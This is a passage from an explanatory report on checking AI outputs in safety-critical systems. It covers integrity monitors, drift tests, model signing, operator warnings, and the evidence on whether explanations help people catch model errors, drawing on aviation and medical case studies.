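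The researchers trained the network on 10,093 images of runways and validated it on 1,261, and its average error was 0.8 pixels. On ordinary images, the sums closely followed the theory. They then shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres to imitate a mistake the network had made on one image. No position of the aircraft could fit such a runway, and the sums were clearly separate from the ordinary ones.

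The check depends on the stated uncertainties being well calibrated. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%. By the formula above, leaving them uncorrected would raise the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 23 from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000. The check also misses errors that are consistent with each other. If all four corners shift together so that they still form a possible view of the runway, the fit is perfect even though the position is wrong.

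*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing bound on position error. For each corner, the program finds the error that would move the estimated position most while disturbing the fit least. It then calculates how large that error could be before the check would probably catch it. The protection level is the largest resulting displacement plus an allowance for ordinary noise.

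In simulations with the camera one kilometre from the runway, the protection level along the flight path was over 400 metres using only the four runway corners. It fell below 26 metres with 30 points along the runway edges, because extra points improve the fit and make a fault easier to detect. At two kilometres, adding the aircraft's orientation from other instruments cut the protection level along the path from over 700 metres to under 140, and the vertical protection level was then about 6 metres.

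Six metres would be within the Category I alert limit, but the simulations used an allowed risk of 1 in 100,000, fifty times the Category I figure for a whole approach. Bruvik and colleagues also assumed that the network gets each corner badly wrong once in 10,000 images, independently of the others. Historical records of satellite faults can support such a figure for GPS, but they had no such records for neural networks and leave the measurement to future work. The result is sensitive to this error rate. If the true rate were 1 in 500, two corners would be wrong at once in about 24 of every million images, more than twice the total allowed risk, and four corners are too few to check for double faults. Fog or glare could also cause errors in several corners together, so the errors may not be independent. The method carries over well from GPS, but its guarantee depends on error measurements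 that do not yet exist.

### Checks on sensors and operating conditions

A compressor has no known shape to compare its readings with, so its monitoring has to combine several weaker checks. The simplest ones run on the data before it reaches the model. A program can reject a temperature of 900 °C, a jump of 40 degrees in a second, or a reading with an old timestamp. It can also flag a value that has not changed for ten minutes, since a working sensor's readings always fluctuate a little. This last check would catch the temperature sensor stuck at 80 °C.

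The next check is whether the machine is inside the operational design domain. Developers have to write the domain down as measurable conditions, such as a load between 60% and 100%, a known gas mixture, and at least ten minutes since the last start. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that EASA wants such a description for the AI component as well as for the whole aircraft system. The component's description is more detailed because developers also use it to judge whether their training data are complete and to define how the component should behave outside the domain.

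Such a check can only cover conditions that someone listed and a sensor measures. If a technician fits a different type of bearing, the load and the gas mixture stay within their limits, so the check misses the change. A model can also fail inside its domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that a model failed to learn because its developers had tuned it for the best overall score.

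### Detecting unfamiliar readings

Each reading can be normal by itself when the combination is not. A *novelty test* measures how far a whole set of readings lies from the training data. Suppose that in the training data vibration averages 3 mm/s with a standard deviation of 1, temperature averages 75 °C with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation ρ between them is 0.8. Let a and b be the numbers of standard deviations by which the vibration and temperature readings differ from their averages. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* is

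D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

At 5 mm/s and 85 °C, vibration and temperature are both two standard deviations above average, and D² is 4.4. At 5 mm/s and 65 °C, D² is 40, because a compressor that vibrates strongly is rarely cool. For bell-shaped data, the probability that a familiar pair of readings has a D² above a threshold T is again e^(−T/2).

Now suppose the temperature sensor sticks at 80 °C while vibration goes on varying as usual. With one reading a minute, the test would perform as follows:

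| Threshold for D² | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Readings from the stuck sensor that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 5% | 72 | 69% |
| 9.2 | 1% | 14 | 82% |
| 13.8 | 0.1% | 1 | 91% |

The test misses most of these readings because 80 °C is an ordinary temperature at most levels of vibration. The simple check for a frozen value is much better at detecting this fault.

A high distance doesn't prove that the output is wrong, either. The fault alarm at 6 mm/s and 80 °C has a D² of 14.4, so the novelty test would flag it at all three thresholds. Real faults are unfamiliar because they are rare. If the software suppressed every score with a high distance, it would silence the alarm when the bearing was failing.

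Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors treat an input as unfamiliar because the model is uncertain about it, or because it lies far from the training data in the model's internal features. Neither condition is the same as coming from outside the training distribution, so these detectors make errors that larger models and more data do not remove. Imperfect detectors can still be useful. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a novelty detector combined with a small model that screens a chatbot's conversations for safety outperformed a screening model 20 times larger.

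### Drift over time

*Drift* is a gradual change in the data or in what the data mean. A temperature sensor that reads 2 °C too low is off by only 0.4 standard deviations, so a test of single readings will hardly notice it. Averaging makes small shifts visible. For n independent readings with an old average μ and standard deviation σ, the test is

z = (new average − μ) / (σ / √n)

With 100 readings, the denominator is 0.5 °C, so a shift of 2 °C moves z by 4. If the software raises a flag when z is above 3 or below −3, it will catch this shift 84% of the time and raise a false alarm in 0.27% of tests when nothing has changed. The readings must be far enough apart to be independent. At one reading an hour, the test takes about four days, which is fast enough for a slow drift but too slow for a sudden failure.

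Tests on the inputs cannot detect a change in what the readings mean. If new bearings run safely at 6 mm/s, for example, that vibration level no longer indicates the same risk. The plant can detect this change only by comparing alarms with what technicians find. At the rate in the earlier test records, one compressor raises about eight alarms a year, most of them false, so detecting the change from a single machine may take years. When engineers know they have changed the equipment or the process, they should treat the old performance figures as out of date without waiting for a statistical test.

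### A second model and a safe mode

A simpler model can check the main one. The plant could run the three-parameter formula alongside its neural network and flag large disagreements. But if both models use the same faulty sensor, they will agree on a wrong answer. A better second model would use other measurements, such as oil pressure or motor current. In EGNOS, one processing chain checks the other, and the two use data from separate sets of ground stations built by different manufacturers. For a compressor, a disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong but doesn't show which, and often it will be the simpler one.

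The comparison is much stronger when the correct answers already exist, which is not the case for a worn bearing. Werner and colleagues describe ACAS X, which tells pilots how to avoid a collision by looking up advice in tables. These tables are difficult to fit on certified aircraft hardware. A neural network can compress them, but with some loss. A hybrid design called Safety Net saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data remain correct.

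Once a check fails, the system needs a *fallback*, a simpler way of working that doesn't depend on whatever failed. An aircraft that loses its vision system can use other instruments. The compressor could fall back on a fixed alarm at 7 mm/s from a separate vibration sensor. If the AI system controls the shutdown, a conventional protection circuit could take over, or the machine could stop. Stopping is safe for many compressors but not for an aircraft in flight, so designers have to choose the safe mode for each system.

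The available time determines who makes the switch. EGNOS uses automatic safety devices because six seconds is too short for its ground staff to act. A plant supervisor who has half an hour can decide whether to keep running on the fixed alarm. The software should restore the AI output only after the checks have passed for some time, or the display may flicker between the two modes.

### Can the data and the model be traced?

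All these checks depend on recent data and on the intended model running. Old data can mislead even if every value was correct when measured. EGNOS receivers widen their protection levels when they miss messages, to account for the missing corrections. A compressor display could show the time of the last reading and remove the score if no new reading arrives within a fixed time. It should also record which sensor produced each value and when that sensor was last calibrated.

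CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can manipulate data and models to cause wrong outputs or bypass safety measures, and that a central store of plant data can help them plan a more targeted attack. EGNOS protects its messages against transmission errors with a checksum, a number computed from the data that almost certainly will not match if an error changes the data. But an attacker who alters the data can compute a new checksum that matches.

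A *digital signature* also protects against deliberate changes. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the file, the plant's computer recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature using the supplier's public key. Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the model works or that nobody tampered with the training data.

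A supplier can also replace the model with a properly signed new version without telling anyone. The alarm threshold, the calibration and the published accuracy may then no longer apply. A plant can guard against this by refusing automatic installation and running a fixed set of old cases through each new version. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the plant can run those cases every day and look for changes in the scores.

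Logs let staff trace which outputs a problem affected. For each output, the system should store the inputs, the time, the model version, the results of the checks and what the operator did. If staff discover at 06:00 that a sensor has been stuck since 02:14, they can find every decision that relied on it during that time. If each entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous one, later deletions or changes are easier to detect.

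After an accident, it can be hard to tell how much old data contributed and how much excessive trust in a system did. Press reports on the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, cite outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies targeting software to the US military, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

### What the operator should see

A general warning such as "low confidence" gives an operator little to act on, because a stuck sensor and an unfamiliar vibration pattern need different responses. The warning should state what failed, what it affects and what to do. For the compressor, the messages might be:

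| What failed | What it affects | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature reading has not changed since 02:14 | All fault scores since 02:14. The separate vibration alarm still works. | Read the gauge at the machine. Review decisions made since 02:14. |
| Compressor started 4 minutes ago, outside the tested conditions | Fault scores for the next 6 minutes, which tend to be too high | Use the separate vibration alarm until then. |
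| Readings are unlike the training data | This fault score. The machine may have a real fault. | Send a technician. Do not dismiss the alarm. |
| Model file has no valid signature | All fault scores | Do not use the scores. Call the control-system engineer. |

The message about the stuck sensor gives the time the problem began, because the check takes ten minutes to recognise a frozen value. Scores from those ten minutes looked normal, and someone may already have acted on them. The plant should tell operators about this delay in advance, as aviation does with its time to alert.

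Operators also need to know that the checks are running, since a crashed monitor produces no warnings. The display can show when each check last passed and raise an alarm if that was too long ago.

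## Can a record of reliability replace an account of the logic?

Staff at a plant with a year of test records, calibrated scores and working sensor checks may see no need to know how their compressor model turns readings into scores. Doctors use many treatments on that basis, and several writers on medical AI think a good record should be enough for AI too. Others reply that a model with a good record can still have a fault that people would find only by looking at its logic.

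### Four combinations

A system can be reliable or unreliable, and its operator may or may not know its logic:

| System | What the operator can do | What she cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, logic known | Act on the output, and work out which changes at the plant would spoil it | Rule out faults that neither the tests nor the account of the logic covers |
| Reliable, logic unknown | Act on the output while conditions match the tests | Tell whether a new type of bearing matters |
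| Unreliable, logic known | Work around the known faults, for example by allowing for high scores after a start | Act on the output without checking it |
| Unreliable, logic unknown | Treat an alarm as a reason to look at the machine | Tell good outputs from bad ones |

Operators are rarely sure which row applies, because a reliability figure is an estimate from past cases. The dispute is mostly about systems that seem reliable but whose logic nobody can follow.

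### The argument that validation is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that this was false. If an opaque system makes fewer errors than a readable one, choosing the readable one can harm patients. A doctor's judgement is also hard to inspect, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be what led her to it.

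Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* with a theory called *computational reliabilism*. According to this theory, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. A hospital may therefore trust a system that calculates chemotherapy doses if the hospital has good evidence that the system is reliable. That evidence can come from comparing outputs with known answers and experimental data, from checking that results are not an artefact of the model, from the history of similar systems, and from expert judgement.

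Durán and Jongsma also object that if one program explains another, users need a reason to trust the explaining program, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a three-parameter formula that is itself the computation. They count transparency as a further sign of reliability, so they are less opposed to explanation than their argument first suggests.

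Nor do they think a trustworthy result is enough to decide what to do. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the result and put safety first. In the same way, an operator with a trustworthy estimate of a 20% chance of a fault still has to decide whether to stop the compressor.

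Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that post hoc explanations can do harm. Such explanations give people "ersatz understanding", the impression that they understand the model when they don't. A simple explanation of a complex model can also make users overconfident. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that explanations can help people study a model in general. They doubt that explanations are useful for a single patient, because a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition.

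Babic and colleagues want regulators to demand more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, instead of requiring explanations. The trials would show how a system performs in the hands of its intended users. A doctor can reasonably prescribe an approved drug without having read the trials, because she knows that experts have examined them. The comparison with drugs was weak in 2021 because most AI devices had not gone through a similar process. American regulators had cleared most of them as equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without a trial. A record of reliability at one hospital may also not be enough for another. Durán and Jongsma point out that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

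### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

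*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one method produced readable rules, including one that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

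A normal accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get immediate intensive care, and 25% would die if they were sent home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them is perfectly calibrated on the old records and on new test patients who received the same care at the same hospitals. Removing the asthma rule would make its test results worse. But if a hospital used the 5% prediction as a reason to send these patients home, their risk would rise to 25%. Researchers could have discovered this in a clinical trial, but only after patients had come to harm.

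The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule. They could have corrected for asthma, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not know what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma rule too, but the researchers could simply change the weight.

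Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It has a curve for each of 46 inputs and ten terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method, so on these data the readable model was no less accurate. The model had again learned that asthma lowers the risk. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower it, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. A doctor can remove any of these terms or redraw its curve.

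A readable model still depends on a reader who can recognise a mistake. Caruana and colleagues only suspect that the terms for lung disease and chest pain reflect earlier or more aggressive care. Their model's risk curve also jumps at ages 67 and 86, and they can't tell whether this is due to retirement, different treatment of the very old, or chance patterns in the data. They warn against interpreting the curves as causal, because adding or removing an input would change the curves for the other inputs.

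The asthma rule can also be used to argue for stricter validation. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but the hospital needed to know who could safely stay at home. If the researchers had insisted on validating that second prediction, the old records would not have been enough to approve the model. The argument is right in principle, but someone first has to notice that the two predictions differ, and in this project people noticed because they could read the rule. Caruana (2017) later concluded in a talk that an expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it, even if it has data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95. That requirement would rule out most systems that read medical images, including those that outperform the alternatives in trials.

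### Explanations as safety evidence

Explanations can also help the people who decide whether a system is safe enough to use. In many industries, developers have to present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) sets out part of a safety case for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient may develop pneumonia. The researchers chose the network because it had an AUC of 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression, and they used explanation methods to examine it.

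One of their questions was whether to train on patients whose breathing tube had to be put back within 48 hours, since doctors may have removed it too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and the accuracy hardly differed. But the network trained with them wrongly predicted that one patient who still needed the ventilator was ready to come off it. The researchers then calculated which training cases had contributed most to this error. Three of the 15 most harmful were patients whose tube had been put back, so they left that group out. The accuracy figures would have given them little reason to exclude the group, although examining a single prediction is weak evidence for that choice.

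They also ranked the inputs by their average importance across all the data. The patient's level of sedation came first and the share of oxygen in the supplied air second, which fits a checklist that doctors use. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence. A ranking like this can show that a model relies on something irrelevant, but it could easily miss the asthma rule, because asthma does matter in pneumonia and the model got the direction of its effect wrong.

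Jia and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations for one patient. Reversing the model's prediction required changes to at least five inputs, which suggests that an error in a single reading would not have reversed it. They say that many more patients would need to be checked before this counts as evidence about the whole model. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot establish safety on their own, and that clinical trials will often still be necessary.

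McDermid and colleagues expect explanations to become more important in such arguments, because they doubt that machine learning will ever be tested as rigorously as conventional software. Weak testing is a good reason to look for more evidence, but it doesn't make an unfaithful explanation more reliable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two accidents in older automation show what happens when operators lack information about logic or reliability. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight-control function called MCAS but left it out of the pilots' manual. When a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser on the tail. It used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors. If the pilots countered it with their electric trim switches, it could start again five seconds after they let go.

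By October 2018, the aircraft had been in airline service for about 17 months without a fatal accident. That month, a Lion Air flight took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators listed several contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the lack of information about the system in manuals and training. A warning that the two sensors disagreed also did not appear, because Boeing had not enabled it correctly.

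The crew therefore lacked both an account of the logic and an integrity warning. The good record could not replace the account, because it included too few sensor faults to show what MCAS would do during one. But disclosure might not have been enough. The day before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely without knowing about MCAS. After the crash, Boeing and the American aviation authority reminded airlines of that procedure, and Boeing told them about MCAS. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew with a similar fault switched off the motor but could not move the stabiliser by hand, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report. The motor later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

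American accident investigators found that when Boeing tested how pilots would respond to MCAS, it had not simulated the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so pilots in a real emergency had much more to deal with than those in the tests. Boeing eventually changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once each time the angle becomes too steep. An explanation could have helped the crews identify the problem sooner, but the design still required them to solve it within minutes.

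### The Patriot losses of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired, and both airmen died. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

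The British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognize false alarms. The system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also broader than the threat from Iraq required, so an aircraft on the wrong flight path could meet them. The battery received no signal identifying the Tornado as friendly.

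In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low error rate could be fatal. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false classifications alongside nine real attacks. The identification equipment had also performed poorly in training exercises, but nobody had acted on that record.

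The Patriot crews mainly lacked information about reliability, especially how often the system mistook friendly aircraft for missiles when friendly aircraft were so common. Knowing the classification criteria would also have helped them see which aircraft could look like a missile. Neither kind of information would necessarily have saved the Tornado, because a crew that believes a missile is coming at it has a strong reason to fire, and this one had little else to check against. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. A rule to hold fire until a second source confirmed the threat would have been a more dependable protection, though it would have put the crew at some risk if the missile was real.

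### When a record is enough

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that people don't have to choose between validation and explanation. They think that every medical system should be thoroughly evaluated, and that whether it also needs an explanation depends on its use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need one. A system that predicts complications might, if doctors are supposed to judge the reasons for the prediction.

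Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with medicines. They argue that only specialists may operate X-ray machines because users of complex equipment need some knowledge of how it works to control the ways it can fail. Clinical trials are also slow and expensive, and most drugs that enter them fail, so developers can save time by using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. In reply to Ghassemi and colleagues, Cinà and colleagues accept that a highlighted patch of an image doesn't reveal what the network recognised there, but they argue that a highlighted glucose value is different, because a doctor knows what it means and can judge whether it should matter.

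The argument for validation holds if the record measures the decision the operator has to make, the conditions under which it was collected still apply, and it includes enough cases to put a useful upper limit on the rate of failures that matter. Babic and colleagues, for example, consider accuracy more important than understanding for software that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat. The compressor alarm is also a good candidate for validation as long as it only gives advice, because technicians soon find out whether an alarm was real.

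A record of reliability is not enough when failures are too rare to appear in it, as with the sensor fault on the 737 MAX, or when people's own actions have shaped the data. Suppose the plant's staff have always slowed down any compressor that gets hotter than 100 °C. Hot machines then rarely fail in the records, and the model may learn that heat lowers the risk of failure. It will keep performing well until the staff trust its low scores and stop slowing hot machines down. An engineer who can read the model would probably spot the error at once. But an explanation helps only if it is faithful to the model and someone knows enough about compressors to see that the rule is wrong.

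Fairness can be a separate reason to show the logic. If a model decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines, Babic and colleagues would accept somewhat lower accuracy so that everyone can know the criteria beforehand.

### What it means to understand a system

People can have both a record of reliability and an account of the logic without understanding either. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) focus on the people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Now that AI can write coherent documents and companies are under pressure to move quickly, a safety case may exist without anyone understanding the system.

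They take their definition of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Roughly, a person understands a subject if they hold a connected body of information about it that is grounded in fact and responsive to reasons, and can draw conclusions from it and act on it. Simplifications are allowed if they are true enough for the decision. For example, engineers can treat the compressor's readings as independent for some purposes, but not when they test for unfamiliar combinations of heat and vibration.

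Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they understand the system in its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision, and why they framed it that way. They should be able to explain each of these, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise their view of it. They should also write down what they don't understand and whether it matters.

For an operator, this would mean testing whether she can use what she has been told. She might have to predict what will happen to the fault score if the temperature sensor sticks, or say whether last year's accuracy figures still apply after an overhaul. However, Barrett and colleagues designed their method for deployment decisions, and tried it on a fictional robotics company and a published argument about the dangers of superhuman AI. They have not yet given their tests of understanding to real decision-makers.

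## Do explanations help people catch a system's errors?

An operator can understand an explanation without it changing her decision. Researchers therefore test whether explanations improve decisions by showing them to one group of people, withholding them from another, and counting how many of the system's errors each group catches. In most of these experiments, explanations of a system's logic did not help people catch errors, and in some, people who saw them caught fewer. Explanations helped most clearly when they made the output easy to check.

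### How such an experiment works

A plant could run such an experiment on a model that sorts vibration recordings. Each technician judges 100 recordings as healthy or faulty and sees the model's answer, which is right in 80 cases. Half of the technicians also see an explanation. With made-up numbers, the average technician might do as follows:

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
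| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 78 |

Technicians who see the explanation are more accurate than those who don't (78% versus 74%), but they catch fewer of the model's errors. They agree with the model more often, which raises their accuracy because the model is better at the job than they are. If the model had been right in only 50 cases and the technicians had behaved the same way, the explanation would have lowered accuracy from 65% to 60%. Researchers therefore have to count separately how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones.

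In many early studies, people did better with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone, but the AI would have done better still by itself. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies. In one, a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

The test cases must also include some wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but the advice in that study was always correct, so nobody could accept bad advice. The number of possible answers also affects how much people seem to over-rely on the model. Someone who ignores the model and guesses between "healthy" and "faulty" will agree with half of its wrong answers, which looks like overreliance.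 With four possible answers, a guesser agrees with only a quarter of them.

When the output is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards it:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |system's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose an operator expects a compressor to run for another 40 hours, the model predicts 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 hours toward the model's prediction, so the weight is 0.75. The weight measures how much she relied on the model, but not whether she should have, so researchers have to compare the weights for good and bad predictions.

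A false explanation is another useful control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) shuffled the explanations for ten cases, without telling the doctors, so that the contributions appeared next to the wrong inputs. If a shuffled explanation sways doctors as much as a real one, they are probably responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

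### Why reported trust is a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust a system, or how useful they find its explanations, is easier than measuring their decisions, but their answers often don't match what they do. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, 70% of participants found the AI helpful when it came with explanations written by a person, compared with 57% when it showed only its answer and confidence. The explanations did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

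*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on apartment prices in which people's ratings and decisions also differed. On a five-point scale, people were a quarter of a point more confident in a simple model they could read than in a complex one they could not. But their own price estimates were equally close to both models' predictions. The difference in confidence did not appear when the experiment was repeated.

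People may prefer the displays that help them least. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study that made people think before relying on the AI, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Those versions reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct advice.

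Studies of explanations in medical imaging still rely heavily on opinions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for trust and understandability. Heat maps highlight the areas of an image that most influenced the model. A survey can't show whether the maps would have improved the clinicians' diagnoses.

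### What happened when people saw the logic

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can read a model are better at noticing when it goes wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and published their hypotheses beforehand. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula. One version of the formula used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the price it produced. Both versions gave the same prices for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's estimates for those apartments came from what they were shown.

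Seeing the two-input formula helped people predict the model's price. But on ordinary apartments, where following the model would have improved their estimates, they followed it no more closely than people who could not see the formula. The model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because of the bathrooms, and people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. On a similar apartment with two bathrooms, people with any version of the model did worse than people without one.

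Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures on the screen distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the readable version disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more than people without the warning, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The participants were not property experts, and distraction is only one possible explanation. Still, the result suggests a warning about unfamiliar readings would help a compressor operator more than a permanent display of the model's weights.

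Bansal and colleagues studied explanations of single outputs. They recruited 1,626 people online and had them judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answer questions from the American law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of the words that supported the answer (for reviews) or a short written argument (for law school questions).

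On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people. Explanations written by a person did no better than automatic ones on the reviews, so the quality of the automatic explanations can't be the only problem.

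A highlighted phrase or a short argument supports one answer, and it can be persuasive even when that answer is wrong. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried explanations that also showed the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI helped only if they then found the right answer themselves.

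Professionals can be misled in the same way. For Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 American hospital clinicians assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of them also saw heat maps of the X-rays:

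| | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. With the biased model, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. A worthwhile benefit is therefore still possible, but the study gives little support for relying on heat maps to expose a biased model.

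One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, the model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To spot the bias from these maps, a clinician would have had to see the highlighted bones, realise that the model was using them as a sign of age, and conclude that its pneumonia score was worthless. A message saying "this score depends mainly on the patient's age" would have left much less to work out.

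A study in the 2026 imaging review also found little benefit from showing the areas of a scan that influenced the model. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a map of those areas as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the surgeons went through the conditions in that order, part of the improvement may have come from looking at the scans again.

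Written reasoning from a language model may work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians assessed radiology cases most accurately when they saw a model's step-by-step reasoning, compared with seeing only its diagnosis, seeing several possible diagnoses, or having no help. Written reasoning can mention a specific finding that a radiologist can look for in the image, whereas a heat map only marks an area. This is one of the more encouraging results with professionals, but higher overall accuracy can come from accepting more correct diagnoses as well as from catching more wrong ones.

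### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues think many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. Someone answering a question about a text, for example, may need as long to check a written explanation as to read the text. To test this, they ran five experiments with 731 people recruited online, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in trials. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

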